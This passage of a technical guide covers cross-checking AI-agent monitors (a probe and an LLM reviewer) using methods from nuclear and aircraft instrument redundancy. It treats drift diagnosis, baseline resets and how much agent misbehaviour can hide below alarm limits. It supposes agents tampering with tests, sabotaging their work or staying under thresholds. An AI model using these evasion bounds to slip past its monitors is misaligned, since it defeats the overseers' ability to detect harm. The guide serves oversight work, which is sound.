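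All these charts can miss a change that affects only a small part of the work. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) charts the average of the largest prediction errors rather than of all errors. It also divides a limited number of labels between areas where errors have been large and areas that nobody has checked recently. On synthetic data and British electricity prices, this approach detected local changes with fewer labels than other methods did. A company could divide its staff's reading time in the same way, between kinds of work where disagreements exceed the prediction and kinds that nobody has read for weeks.

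## Finding which monitor moved after an alarm

When disagreements rise from 47 a day to 62, a control chart does not show whether the probe, the reviewer or the tasks changed. Comparing each monitor with the average of the two doesn't show which monitor moved either. If the reviewer's scores rise by 1 and the probe's stay where they were, the average rises by 0.5, which puts the reviewer 0.5 above it and the probe 0.5 below. Those distances would be the same if the probe's scores had fallen by 1 and the reviewer's had not changed.

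Engineers have the same problem with duplicate instruments in nuclear plants and aircraft. They solve it with evidence from outside the pair.

### Nuclear plants: each instrument against a best estimate

US nuclear plants have traditionally calibrated their safety instruments by hand whenever they refuel, about every two years. Coble, Meyer and colleagues (2012), in *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension*, report that over 90% of transmitters stay within their limits from one refuelling to the next, and that calibration sometimes causes faults, for example when a technician leaves a valve in the wrong position. A company that readjusts both AI monitors after every alarm runs a similar risk of introducing a fault into a monitor that was working.

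Hashemian (1995), in *On-Line Testing of Calibration of Process Instrumentation Channels in Nuclear Power Plants*, tested an alternative on about 170 signals at the McGuire plant in North Carolina. The method estimates the true value of a quantity, such as the water level in a steam generator, and subtracts that estimate from each instrument's reading. Engineers plot the difference over the fuel cycle (the period between refuellings), and a drifting instrument's line slopes away from zero. The estimate can be the average of duplicate instruments, a model's prediction from other measurements, or the reading of a reference instrument calibrated before and after the cycle.

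Averages work well when there are many instruments. As a reactor warms up after refuelling, its coolant has nearly the same temperature everywhere, so dozens of thermometers should agree. In one test, 24 precise thermometers averaged 540.73°F, and all were within 0.24°F of that average, inside the limit of 0.5°F. Hashemian used the average to check 13 less precise thermometers and found one that read 23.7°F too high. If he had averaged all 37 together, the faulty one would have raised the average by 0.6°F, enough to make good thermometers look faulty.

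When there are only a few instruments, the one that drifts pulls the average along with it. Hashemian's acceptance limits allow for this. For the four water-level channels of a steam generator at McGuire, the calculation runs as follows:

- Six independent sources of error, including drift and temperature effects, combine to 3.01% of the instrument's range. (Their squares add, and 3.01% is the square root of the total.)
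- The average of the four channels has an uncertainty of 1.13%, which leaves 1.88%.
- A channel that drifts by 1% raises the average by 0.25%, so only three-quarters of its drift is visible. Three-quarters of 1.88% is 1.41%.
- The monitoring equipment's own error takes another 0.05%, so the limit is 1.36%.

The NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (2006), a report for the US nuclear regulator, describes two such limits. Beyond the lower one, technicians calibrate the instrument at the next refuelling. Beyond the upper one, the plant treats it as inoperable. The upper limit also allows for the uncertainty of the estimate, but by subtracting squares:

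limit = √(allowance² − uncertainty²)

A further term covers plants that watch an instrument at only one operating level. Without that term, an allowance of 10 and an uncertainty of 6 give a limit of 8, while Hashemian's direct subtraction gives 4. Under either rule, no usable limit remains once the uncertainty reaches the allowance. A plant that checks every three months in an 18-month cycle can use only 15/18 of its drift allowance, because the instrument may keep drifting until the next check.

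If all the instruments drift together, their differences from the average stay near zero. In one of Hashemian's laboratory tests, five signals drifted together and the plot of deviations looked normal. One of the five came from a calibrated reference sensor, which had moved with the others, so the measured quantity must have changed. Without the reference, nobody could have ruled out a fault common to all the sensors. The regulator's conditions therefore require plants to calibrate at least one of each group of duplicate instruments every cycle, in rotation. If that instrument is unexpectedly out of calibration, technicians have to check all the others.

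The NRC accepted a version of this method for pressure transmitters in August 2021, according to its *Online Monitoring Technology to Extend Calibration Intervals of Nuclear Plant Pressure Transmitters* (2021). AMS, the company that carried out Hashemian's project and now sells the technology, says it is approved for use at six reactor units.

### Aircraft: two sensors detect a fault, three can locate it

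If every healthy sensor reads within δ of the true value, two healthy sensors can differ by at most 2δ. *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection* (AP, Babu and John, 2025) explains that a larger difference proves that at least one of them is faulty, but not which. With three sensors, of which at most one is faulty, the two healthy ones outvote the third. In general, a system needs 2f + 1 sensors to locate f simultaneous faults, and a split of two against two cannot be resolved. Sensors can also agree to within 2δ when one of them is faulty. For example, a sensor that is off by 3δ goes undetected if the others are off by δ in the same direction.

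Noise has no fixed limit in practice, so engineers set a threshold by probability. NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* gives the rule for the Shuttle: three standard deviations (3σ) for a single sensor, and √2 × 3σ for the difference between two, because both contribute noise. If the noise is normal and independent, H is the threshold and f is a shift in one sensor, then

false-alarm probability = 2 × [1 − Φ(H/√2σ)]

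missed-fault probability = Φ((H − f)/√2σ) − Φ((−H − f)/√2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table uses the Shuttle's threshold and assumes that each reading's noise is independent of the last.

| Shift in one sensor | Chance that one reading misses it | Average readings until one crossing | Average readings until three crossings in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
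| None | – | 370 | 51 million |
| 3σ | 81% | 5.3 | 180 |
| 6σ | 11% | 1.1 | 3.8 |

At 100 readings a second, a system that reacted to every crossing would raise a false alarm about every four seconds. Requiring three crossings in a row reduces that to one every six days. Aircraft software does this with a persistence counter, which adds one for each consecutive bad reading and returns to zero after a good one. When the count reaches a limit, the software stops using the sensor. This adds little delay when the shift is large, but a 3σ shift takes 180 readings to confirm instead of 5.

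A pair of sensors can still be very reliable if a separate test shows which one has failed. Hu and Seiler, in *A Probabilistic Method for Certification of Analytically Redundant Systems*, analyse an aircraft that switches to a backup sensor when such a test detects a fault in the main one. Let q be the chance that a sensor fails within an hour, D the chance that the test catches a failure in time, and F the chance of a false alarm within the hour. The chance that the whole system fails is approximately

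q(1 − D) + Dq² + Fq(1 − q)

Suppose an aircraft has a main sensor and a backup, each with probability q of failing in a given hour. A test detects a failure of the main sensor with probability D and raises a false alarm with probability F. The system fails if the test misses a failure of the main sensor, if both sensors fail, or if a false alarm switches the aircraft to a backup that then fails. If q is 1 in 1,000, D is 99% and F is 1%, the system fails about once in 48,000 hours, compared with once in 1,000 for a single sensor. If F is greater than D, the pair is less reliable than one sensor. This result requires a test that uses measurements independent of both sensors.

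### A procedure for AI monitors

The company can get its independent evidence from an anchor set, a fixed set of cases with known labels that every monitor scores again at intervals. But simpler checks come first. *A Fault Integrator Based Vote&Monitor Design for Gracefull Degradation*, by Arslan, Tugrul and colleagues, describes aircraft software in which each sensor's self-test comes before any comparison. The program then looks for a sensor that has differed from the median for a long time. NASA's engineers also had to make sure the readings they compared were valid and came from the same moment.

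**The company should check for missing or failed readings.** Both monitors should have returned a real score for every task, based on the same version of the record. A common fault is recording a failed call as a score of zero, which counts as a pass. If this happens to 5% of the reviewer's calls, its flags fall from 40 a day to 38. Disagreements stay at about 47, because some of the lost flags were shared with the probe, and each of those becomes a new disagreement. No chart would show the fault, so the company has to count timeouts, empty answers and cut-off records directly.

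**Rescoring the anchor set** can help show which monitor moved. The set might hold 400 saved records, half of them benign and half staged misbehaviour. It needs the misbehaviour because a monitor that has stopped working and gives only low scores looks healthy on benign tasks, where a low score is the right answer. The Space Shuttle's rate gyros, which measure rotation, had a similar problem. They normally read close to zero in orbit, so a gyro that failed at zero was impossible to detect, even with four of them. If two failed that way unnoticed, the software could later reject the ones that worked. The set also needs cases near each monitor's cut-off, where a monitor that is accurate on ordinary cases may be wrong, just as a reactor instrument that is accurate at the plant's usual operating level may be wrong near the level that should trigger a shutdown.

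To find which monitor moved, the company reruns each one on the same records and compares the new verdicts with the old. The reviewer changes a few verdicts on any rerun, so the comparison has to allow for those. For the probe, the company should save the activations as well as the text. If the probe gives the same scores as before on the saved activations but different scores when the agent's model processes the text again, the agent's model has changed and the probe has not.

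A limit for the anchor scores can follow the nuclear rule. Suppose the company can accept a shift of 0.10 in a monitor's average anchor score and can measure the shift to within 0.06. The limit is then 0.10 minus 0.06, or 0.04, and any measured shift above it needs investigation. If the uncertainty were 0.10, the limit would be zero, and the anchor set would be too small to be useful.

One way to find which monitor moved is to compare each monitor's flag count on live traffic with its own past counts. In a normal week, each monitor flags about 280 benign tasks, with a standard deviation of about 17 if the days vary only by chance. If the reviewer flags 400 in a week and the probe flags 285, the reviewer has probably changed, although a new kind of task could have affected it alone. A steady count doesn't prove that a monitor is unchanged. Hashemian shows how a sensor that drifts downwards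 can give a flat reading while the quantity it measures rises. Similarly, a reviewer that has become more lenient could keep flagging about 280 tasks a week if the work became more suspicious.

**Disagreements can be broken down by which reviewer flagged the task and by kind of task.** A reviewer that has become stricter flags more tasks alone, usually across several kinds of work. If only the mix of work has changed, the disagreement rate within each kind stays the same. Together with the anchor results, this breakdown usually narrows the cause to one of four possibilities.

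| Anchor scores | Disagreement rate within each kind of work | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor's moved | Changed | That monitor, or a model it depends on |
| Both steady | Steady | A new mix of tasks |
| Both steady | Changed | New work within one kind, or a change in the agent's behaviour |
| Both moved | Either | Something shared, such as the record format or a common supplier |

**People should label a random sample of tasks.** This step is essential because the monitors may be working properly and flagging real misbehaviour, as in the third row of the table. The labellers should not know which monitor flagged a task, or they may defer to the one they trust more. The sample should also include some tasks that both monitors passed.

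The company should test the procedure before a real alarm by breaking a copy of each monitor. Arslan and colleagues' first tests, which were handwritten, covered only 62% of their algorithm, and the team found three errors in its logic.

### A week in which the traffic changed

Disagreements rise to 62 a day and the CUSUM raises an alarm. No scores are missing. On the 400 anchors, the probe changes one verdict and the reviewer changes seven, three towards a flag and four away from one. That is normal for a rerun. On live traffic, each monitor now flags 53 tasks a day instead of 40. Disagreements in each direction have risen from about 24 to 31 a day, so neither monitor has become stricter than the other. The breakdown by kind of work accounts for the whole rise.

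| Kind of work | Tasks before | Tasks now | Disagreement rate, before and now | Disagreements before | Disagreements now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy successes | 1,600 | 1,300 | 1% | 16 | 13 |
| Failed tasks | 300 | 600 | 6% | 18 | 36 |
| Unusual work | 100 | 100 | 13% | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2.35%, then 3.1% | 47 | 62 |

Suppose the number of failed tasks has doubled, and an engineer finds that a faulty test server has been rejecting good code since Monday. The monitors need no adjustment, and setting new alarm thresholds would be a mistake because the traffic will return to normal once someone repairs the server.

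Someone should still read a sample of the failed tasks, because an agent whose correct code keeps failing has a reason to tamper with the tests. If 40 randomly chosen disagreements among the failed tasks contain no misbehaviour, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 7% of all such disagreements do. This is weak assurance, but a sample of that size would reveal widespread tampering.

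### A week in which the reviewer changed

This time disagreements rise to 70 a day. The mix of work is the same as before, and no scores are missing. The probe still flags 40 tasks, but the reviewer flags 70.

| Tasks a day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitors flag | 16 | 20 |
| Only the probe flags | 24 | 20 |
| Only the reviewer flags | 24 | 50 |

Disagreements have increased in every kind of work, from 16 to 26 among easy successes, 18 to 26 among failed tasks and 13 to 18 in unusual work. On the anchors, the probe changes one verdict. The reviewer changes 36, with 30 tasks going from pass to flag and 6 from flag to pass. If the reviewer were no stricter than before, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split this lopsided would occur less than once in 10,000 times. (This comparison of the two directions is McNemar's test.)

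The supplier's records show an update to the reviewer's model over the weekend. To confirm the cause, the company rescores one day's tasks with the old version. The old version flags 41 of them, and disagreements return to 48. Suppliers sometimes withdraw old versions, in which case the best remaining evidence is the anchor scores from before the update.

Staff can also use the known labels to check whether the update helped. Of the 30 anchors that the reviewer newly flags, 8 are staged misbehaviour that it used to miss and 22 are benign, so the new version catches more misbehaviour but also raises more false alarms. To check real traffic, staff read 50 of the week's 350 tasks that only the reviewer flagged, and find misbehaviour in two. The true share could be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, so they need to read more before the company decides whether to keep the update and adopt new limits.

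An update to the reviewer can also coincide with a change in traffic. The company can separate their effects by running both versions of the reviewer on tasks from before and after the change. The old version's results on the new tasks show the effect of the traffic, and the new version's results on the old tasks show the effect of the update. If the two effects don't add up to the total change, the update affects the new tasks differently from the old ones, and someone should read the new tasks first.

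### Where monitors differ from instruments

Instruments of the same design often fail independently. Hashemian cites research in which groups of reactor thermometers drifted in random directions, and the regulator's review found few cases of common drift over several decades. AI monitors have no such record of independent failure. Suppose three monitors each miss 20% of misbehaviour. At the correlation of about 0.4 that Kohli measured, a majority vote would miss about 17.5% under a standard model of correlated errors (the beta-binomial). If their misses were independent, it would miss 10.4%.

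A vote can also identify the wrong monitor. If the company adds a second language-model reviewer from the same supplier, one update may shift both reviewers together, and they will outvote the probe, which hasn't changed. Aircraft sensors can share faults too. In November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed off Perpignan in France during a check flight, killing all seven people on board. AIN's *A320 accident crew did not notice jammed AOA probes* (2010) reports that water had entered two of its angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle of the airflow, when technicians rinsed the aircraft without protecting the sensors. The water froze. According to Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the investigators' findings, the crew did not know that the sensors were blocked.

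Aircraft designers therefore also check whether a reading makes sense on its own. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust* gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software checks that the angle-of-attack sensors respond as the nose rises at take-off. The company can similarly insert staged misbehaviour into live traffic and check that each monitor reacts.

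Persistence counters are less useful for tasks than for flight data. AP and colleagues assume that the measured quantity changes little between readings, so the software can safely keep the last good value while it waits. Consecutive tasks are almost unrelated, and an agent may delete a database only once. The company can wait a few days before deciding that a monitor has drifted, but someone should review the first large score gap without waiting for a second.

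Some of the anchor set's labels are uncertain because people disagree about those cases. The company should leave these cases out or label them as unclear. It should not let a language model related to either monitor write the labels, because a monitor that made the same mistakes as that model would then pass every check.

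## Resetting the baseline after a legitimate change

Sometimes an alarm turns out to have a harmless but lasting cause. Suppose the company takes on new customers, who now send 400 of the agent's 2,000 daily tasks. Half of their tasks are unusual but legitimate work, on which the monitors often disagree. Benign disagreement rises from 2.35% to 3.5%, although neither monitor has changed.

| Kind of work | Tasks before | Tasks now | Disagreement rate | Disagreements before | Disagreements now |
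|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy successes | 1,600 | 1,390 | 1% | 16 | 14 |
| Failed tasks | 300 | 330 | 6% | 18 | 20 |
| Unusual work | 100 | 280 | 13% | 13 | 36 |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2.35%, then 3.5% | 47 | 70 |

The company can keep its old limits, let them follow recent data automatically, or replace them once somebody has reviewed the change.

### Three policies for the same change

With a fixed baseline, the daily chart still raises an alarm at 68 disagreements. An ordinary day now has 70, so the alarm goes off on about 62% of days, or 19 times a month. Staff will soon ignore it. If the agent then began to misbehave and caused 10 more disagreements a day, the alarm would go off on 92% of days, but staff who had stopped checking it might not notice the increase.

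Old limits can also hide a later change for the worse. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019) gives an example in which dice rolls stand for successful treatments. The first 15 scores come from an ordinary die, the next 12 have 20 added, and the last three are between 14 and 16. The last three scores still look like a great improvement against limits calculated from the first 15, even though they are well below the 12 before them.

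A moving window recalculates the limits every day from, say, the previous 30 days. If the company applies the usual binomial formula to the window's average, it gets about five alarms after the new customers arrive, nearly all in the first two weeks. If it uses the window's own standard deviation, it gets only about two, because mixing old and new days makes the window look more variable. With this second method, the upper limit is about 100 halfway through the month, so a second problem could easily go unnoticed. After 30 days the window contains only new data, and 70 disagreements count as normal. The same would have happened if the 23 extra disagreements had come from misbehaviour.

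The third policy keeps the old limits until somebody explains the change, then sets new fixed ones. If the review takes a week, the company gets about four alarms with the same cause. The new chart raises an alarm at 95 or more disagreements, or at 45 or fewer. It is somewhat less sensitive, since a CUSUM now takes about nine days instead of seven to detect a rise of 9 disagreements a day.

The company can limit this loss by resetting only the part that changed. The old customers' 1,600 tasks should still produce about 38 disagreements a day, so their chart can keep its 2.35% baseline. The new customers get their own chart, centred on 8.1%. With separate charts, the new customers' larger variation doesn't mask a problem in the old customers' work.

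### What happened when the agents were learning

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compared fixed and moving limits on a simulated group of five agents, each using GPT-4o-mini and a memory of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had answers that never changed, while the answer to each of the other ten had a 4% chance of changing at every step. Each agent started with the answers to a different share of the questions and had to learn the rest by asking the others. Agents that never replaced an old memory fell to about 20% accuracy on the questions with changing answers, so the group could do its job only if it kept learning.

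The researchers converted the agents' answers into vectors, measured how much the whole group differed between steps, and reduced those differences to one number per step. When they calculated limits from steps 100 to 300, the number soon drifted below them as the agents learned, and the chart raised repeated false alarms. When they used a moving window of 200 steps instead, the number stayed mostly within the limits.

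They also proved what a moving window does to a lasting shift. If S is the latest value, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the previous w values, the chart raises an alarm when

|S − m| / s > k

Suppose every value from some step onwards is higher by the same amount. After w steps, the window contains only shifted values, so S and m have both risen by that amount. The difference between them is the same as before the shift, and the alarm probability returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate. A CUSUM has the same weakness if its centre comes from a moving window, because it accumulates evidence of the shift only while the shifted values are filling the window.

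A gradual harmful change may therefore never raise an alarm. In the simulation, one agent began giving false answers. The moving limits detected this when it started abruptly, but when it started slowly they mostly moved with the group's behaviour, while the other agents' accuracy declined and stayed lower. In larger simulations, where a simple rule replaced the language model, slow change sometimes raised the alarm rate modestly and sometimes not at all.

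Helm and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between tolerating legitimate learning and detecting slow harmful change. They prove that moving limits can miss slow harmful change and that fixed limits raise false alarms after a large enough legitimate change. They also state that each kind of limit succeeds where the other fails, but their published proof covers only the failures. Moving limits can also raise false alarms after a legitimate change, as they did when the new customers above arrived all at once.

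The proof assumes that the monitored number varies independently around a constant level when nothing is wrong. The researchers concede that even their own simulation doesn't meet this assumption, though they expect the result to extend to some kinds of dependent data. The proof also assumes that small amounts of misbehaviour shift the number proportionally, and that enough agents misbehave for their combined effect to be predictable. It covers only shifts up to a certain size. The claim that no monitoring procedure could meet both aims against every adversary is a conjecture.

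### Updating only when the data look normal

A more cautious automatic method waits for evidence that recent data are normal before adding them to the baseline. Capizzi and Masarotto (2020) proposed such a rule in *Guaranteed in-control control chart performance with cautious parameter learning*. The program measures each new value's distance from the baseline mean in standard deviations, squares it, and adds up the squares since the last update. It updates the baseline once the sum is less than 1.5*n* − 50, where *n* is the number of new values. Ordinary values add about 1 each, so the first update comes after about 100 of them.

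The rule is not cautious enough for small shifts. A shift of half a standard deviation, or about 3 disagreements a day in the running example, raises the average square from 1 to only 1.25, so the update still happens after about 200 values. In *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning*, Huberts, Goedhart and Does (2022) simulated Shewhart charts with 50 baseline values, and over 60% of the charts absorbed a shift of this size before raising an alarm.

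When the baseline had only 50 values, updating it with some shifted data could still improve detection, because the original estimates were so rough that the extra data helped more than the contamination hurt. With 500 or more values, updating often made detection worse. A company with a month or two of daily rates is closer to 50 values, so it has good reason to extend its baseline. But these simulations used a constant shift, not an agent that adapts to the limits, so the company should add later days only after its staff have read a sample of the tasks from those days.

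### What a reset should require

Wheeler, in *When Do I Recalculate My Limits?*, gives four questions that Perry Regier of Dow Chemical used. Are the data behaving differently from before? Is the reason known? Is the new behaviour desirable? Does the company intend and expect it to continue? If the answer to any of the last three is no, Wheeler advises looking for the cause or removing it, and leaving the limits alone.

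The new customers pass the first two tests. The breakdown by kind of work accounts for the whole rise, and an anchor set can confirm that neither monitor changed, because a change in traffic doesn't affect the anchor cases (*Who Drifted*, 2026). The third test is harder because the company wants the customers but not the 23 extra disagreements. It may be able to remove some of those disagreements by explaining the customers' work in the reviewer's prompt, and it should try that before accepting 70 as normal.

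The cause of the change also has to last. In the dice example in NHS England and NHS Improvement's guide, an analyst sets new limits after only four points, and three later scores fall outside them although the dice have not changed. Wheeler considers limits temporary until they are based on 15 to 20 values, and sees little point in revising them after 50. Daily disagreement rates vary more than most factory measurements, so the company should treat its new limits as temporary for at least the first month.

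Unlike a slow moving window, a reviewed reset requires staff to label a sample of the new cases. The new customers' tasks cause about 32 disagreements a day. If staff read a random 100 of these and find no misbehaviour, they can be 95% confident that misbehaviour accounts for less than about 3% of the new customers' disagreements, or one a day. They should also read some of the new customers' tasks that both monitors passed.

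The monitors may be less accurate on the new work as well as noisier. *PromptOps* (2026) calls it "judge drift" when an unchanged language-model judge agrees less with people because its cases have changed. The company should therefore stage some misbehaviour in tasks like the new customers' and measure the detection rate again. Netflix similarly rechecks the judge that checks its explanations of why it recommends a show. During tests, people rate about 300 new explanations a week, according to *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026). A fall in agreement between the judge and the raters triggers a revision of the judge's instructions, which must pass human review.

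A versioned record of each reset should contain the old and new limits, the date, the versions of both monitors, the cause, the labelled sample and the approver's name. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that investigators need such records of changes and approvals to work out whether a decision contributed to an incident. The company should also mark each reset on the chart, so that anyone comparing April with June can see that the limits changed in May.

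**A cap on total movement** is necessary because a series of resets can move the baseline too far even if each one is reasonable. If each reset raises the baseline by a tenth, seven of them take it from 2.35% to 4.6%. Regulators of medical software face the same problem, which they call bio-creep: each update may be only slightly worse than the last, but the losses accumulate. Simulations in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) regularly produced bio-creep under approval policies that put no limit on the error rate. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that the usual statistical protection fails when the data change over time.

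The company might let its baseline rise to 4%, or 80 disagreements a day, before it has to revalidate the whole cross-check. This cap allows 33 extra disagreements a day, and the reset to 70 uses 23 of them. The baseline also needs a limit on how far it can fall, because two monitors that start making the same mistakes will disagree less.

A second chart should keep the original baseline and never reset. It should plot the monthly average of actual minus predicted daily disagreements, with predictions based on the original rate for each kind of work. The new customers leave this difference near zero. If the rate within each kind of work creeps up over a year, the difference grows, even when each month's increase is too small to notice. With 30 days in each average, a difference of 5 or 6 disagreements a day would stand out. Some legitimate changes will also set off this chart, but few enough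 that somebody can explain each one.

### Planned changes

The company often knows about a change in advance, such as a new version of the reviewer. It can then run the old and new versions side by side before it switches. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, show why comparing average scores is not enough. They had three pairs of successive language models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, score proposals for machine-learning research. They distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy:

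- **The whole scale moves.** Qwen's new version was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations, but the order of the proposals was mostly intact. The user can adjust the cut-off.
- **The order changes.** Some proposals trade places, and no adjustment of the old scores can recover the new order. The user has to score the old cases again.
- **The scores stop distinguishing between cases.** Mistral's new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different explanation for each. The user should not adopt it for that task.

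The Mistral version still distinguished between cases when it reviewed code, so a company can't rely on a test done on a different kind of work. Results on an anchor set can also be misleading. Gemma's new version was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the anchors but only 0.11 stricter on other proposals, and the second figure could be due to chance. Zhang and Yang propose a check that takes about 200 calls to identify which kind of change has occurred. They set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, but the check then gave the right diagnosis on two later pairs of models.

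In the running example, both versions of the reviewer could read every task for two weeks, with only the old version raising alarms. The company first checks that the new version's scores are still spread out, then sets a cut-off that flags 2% of benign tasks. It also checks which tasks the new version flags, because two versions can each flag 40 tasks a day and have only 25 in common.

The comparison is much more precise when both versions read the same tasks. Suppose the old version disagrees with the probe an average of 47 times a day and the new one 55 times. If the two versions had worked in different fortnights, the difference of 8 would have a 95% margin of about ±6, because the work varies from day to day. That variation cancels when the tasks are the same, so if the new version adds 14 disagreements a day and removes 6 others, the margin is only about ±2. The company can then raise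 the centre of its chart by 8 at the switch, without waiting a month for new data. Dudley and Michelson (2026), in *Your control chart might be hiding a process shift right now*, recommend this kind of direct adjustment when the effect of a change is known, and a brief return to the set-up phase when it isn't.

A new agent model needs a different design, because it produces different records from the same request. After refitting the probe and setting its new threshold, the company could send a random tenth of tasks to the new model. Over two weeks that gives 2,800 tasks, with about 66 disagreements expected at the old rate and 98 at 3.5%, which is enough to tell the two rates apart. Random assignment keeps the harder customers from going mostly to one model. If possible, the company should not change the agent and the reviewer in the same two weeks.

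### Carrying a threshold over to new traffic

The case threshold may also need to change when the work changes. For hospitals, *CGR-CUSUM* (2022) advises recalculating a chart's limits after any major change in the patients' risk factors. But until the new customers arrive, the company has none of their benign tasks to calibrate on. If it can forecast the mix of their work, it can reweight the tasks it already has to match.

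Each baseline task gets a weight equal to its kind's share of the new traffic divided by its share of the old. Easy successes get 0.87, failed tasks 1.1 and unusual work 2.8. Suppose the baseline has 10,000 benign tasks, and the gaps on 100 of them exceed the old threshold, which is 1%. If 40 of those are easy successes, 30 are failed tasks and 30 are unusual work, they now count as

40 × 0.87 + 30 × 1.1 + 30 × 2.8 ≈ 152

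The old threshold would therefore give a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, or 30 false alarms a day instead of 20. To stay within its budget, the company raises the threshold until the tasks above it have a total weight of 100. The order-statistic rule assumes equal weights, so its guarantee doesn't apply here. By Kish's formula, the 10,000 weighted tasks give about as much precision as 8,500 equally weighted ones. Once the customers arrive, the company should test the threshold on their actual tasks.

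Reweighting works only for covariate shift, which *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines as a change in the inputs while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Here, the mix of tasks may change, but tasks of the same kind must still produce the same range of score gaps. An update to the reviewer breaks this condition because the same task now gets a different score. New customers also break it if their tasks fail in unfamiliar ways.

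Reweighting also fails for work that is rare in the baseline. If a kind of task accounted for only 5 of the 10,000 baseline tasks and is now 5% of traffic, each of those five gets a weight of 100. A large gap on just one of them would use up the entire 1% budget. If the baseline has no such tasks, reweighting can't add them.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that reweights the baseline automatically and raises an alarm when reweighting stops working. It uses two betting tests like the one described earlier. The first checks whether the inputs have changed, and starts the reweighting if they have. The second checks whether the reweighted baseline still fits the new data. In a simulated example, a model predicts the risk of sepsis from a patient's age. A moderate shift towards younger patients, who were common in the training data, causes no alarm, but a shift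 to much older patients does, because the baseline has too few of them. An alarm without a change in the patients' ages means that the relation between age and risk has changed, for instance because a new infection is especially severe in children.

Wherever it can, the company should base its weights, and the predictions on its second chart, on who sent the request and what they asked for. Customers choose their requests, but the agent partly determines how long a task takes, which tools it uses and whether the task fails. If the agent began to sabotage its own work, more tasks would fail, and weighting by failure would make the extra disagreements look like a harmless change in the mix of tasks.

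## Bounding the harm that can hide below the threshold

Every limit described so far allows some disagreement, and misbehaviour could cause part of it. The company should calculate the largest amount of misbehaviour that would raise no alarm, and how long it could last. It can do this using only its own limits and the normal variation in its counts, without knowing how an agent might stay below the limits or whether any agent would try.

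### The excess that fits under each limit

The monitors normally disagree on 47 tasks a day, with a standard deviation of 6.8, and the daily chart raises an alarm at 68. Misbehaviour could therefore add about 20 disagreements to an average day without raising an alarm. If it did so every day, it would add about 2,000 disagreements in 100 days.

A limit on the total for all 100 days allows a far smaller excess. The expected total is 4,700. High and low days partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only ten times that of a single day, or 68. With the limit set at three standard deviations, an excess of more than about 200 over the whole period would raise an alarm.

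The CUSUM falls between the two. Only the part of a count above 50.4 adds to its sum, so an excess of 3.4 a day could continue indefinitely without raising an alarm. Another 34 can accumulate before the sum reaches its limit.

| Largest hidden excess | 25 days | 100 days | 400 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily three-sigma limit | 500 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| CUSUM | 120 | 370 | 1,400 |
| Three-sigma limit on the whole period's total | 100 | 200 | 400 |

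These are worst cases, because they assume that each day's excess exactly fills the gap between that day's innocent disagreements and the limit. A steady excess is easier to detect, since innocent disagreements will eventually be high enough by chance that the total exceeds the limit.

| Steady excess a day | Average days to an alarm, daily limit | Excess by then | Average days to an alarm, CUSUM | Excess by then |
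|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 360 | 49 | 150 |
| 5 | 56 | 280 | 18 | 90 |
| 10 | 12 | 120 | 6 | 60 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 3 | 50 |

A steady excess of 20 a day would last about two days, not 100. The company should plan for the worst case but expect ordinary faults, such as an agent that has started to cut corners, to produce results closer to those in the second table.

### From disagreements to misbehaving tasks

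A limit on disagreements is only an indirect limit on misbehaviour. Suppose, as before, that the monitors disagree on 40% of misbehaving tasks. Each of these tasks takes the place of a benign one, which would have caused a disagreement 2.35% of the time. If c is the share of misbehaving tasks on which the monitors disagree, then

hidden misbehaving tasks = hidden excess / (c − 0.0235)

An excess of 200 disagreements corresponds to about 530 misbehaving tasks if c is 40%, and about 2,600 if c is 10%. If c were 2.35%, the same as for benign work, the number of disagreements would stay at 47 however many tasks involved misbehaviour.

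The disagreement count leaves out misbehaving tasks on which the monitors agree. If both flag a task, their own alarms should bring it to someone's attention, but a task that both miss raises no alarm. In the earlier example, about 160 of the 530 misbehaving tasks (30%) got past both monitors. At a loss of $5,000 each, those tasks would cost $800,000 in 100 days, even if staff caught everything that either monitor flagged.

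The average loss can also be misleading, because one deleted database might do more harm than hundreds of exaggerated progress reports. A limit on a count cannot protect against a single disastrous task, so the company needs to require advance approval for actions it could not undo.

### Why the allowance grows with the square root of time

The largest excess that fits under a limit on the total doubles when the period becomes four times as long. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) explains why, with the example of a radio sender who tries to stay hidden from a listener measuring the total power on the channel. Over n measurements, the total noise grows in proportion to n, but its random variation grows only in proportion to √n. The listener will notice a signal that adds much more than this variation. The sender's total can therefore grow only with √n, so the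 amount per measurement shrinks towards zero as n increases.

In the running example, the limit on the total allows two extra disagreements a day over 100 days, but only one a day over 400. Waiting helps the company because a lasting excess adds up faster than the noise.

This holds only if the company knows the normal level and the level stays constant. An average taken from 30 days of baseline data has a standard error of 1.2 disagreements a day. That error doesn't cancel over time, since it has the same sign every day. With m days of baseline, the three-sigma allowance over n days is

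3 × 6.8 × √(n + n²/m)

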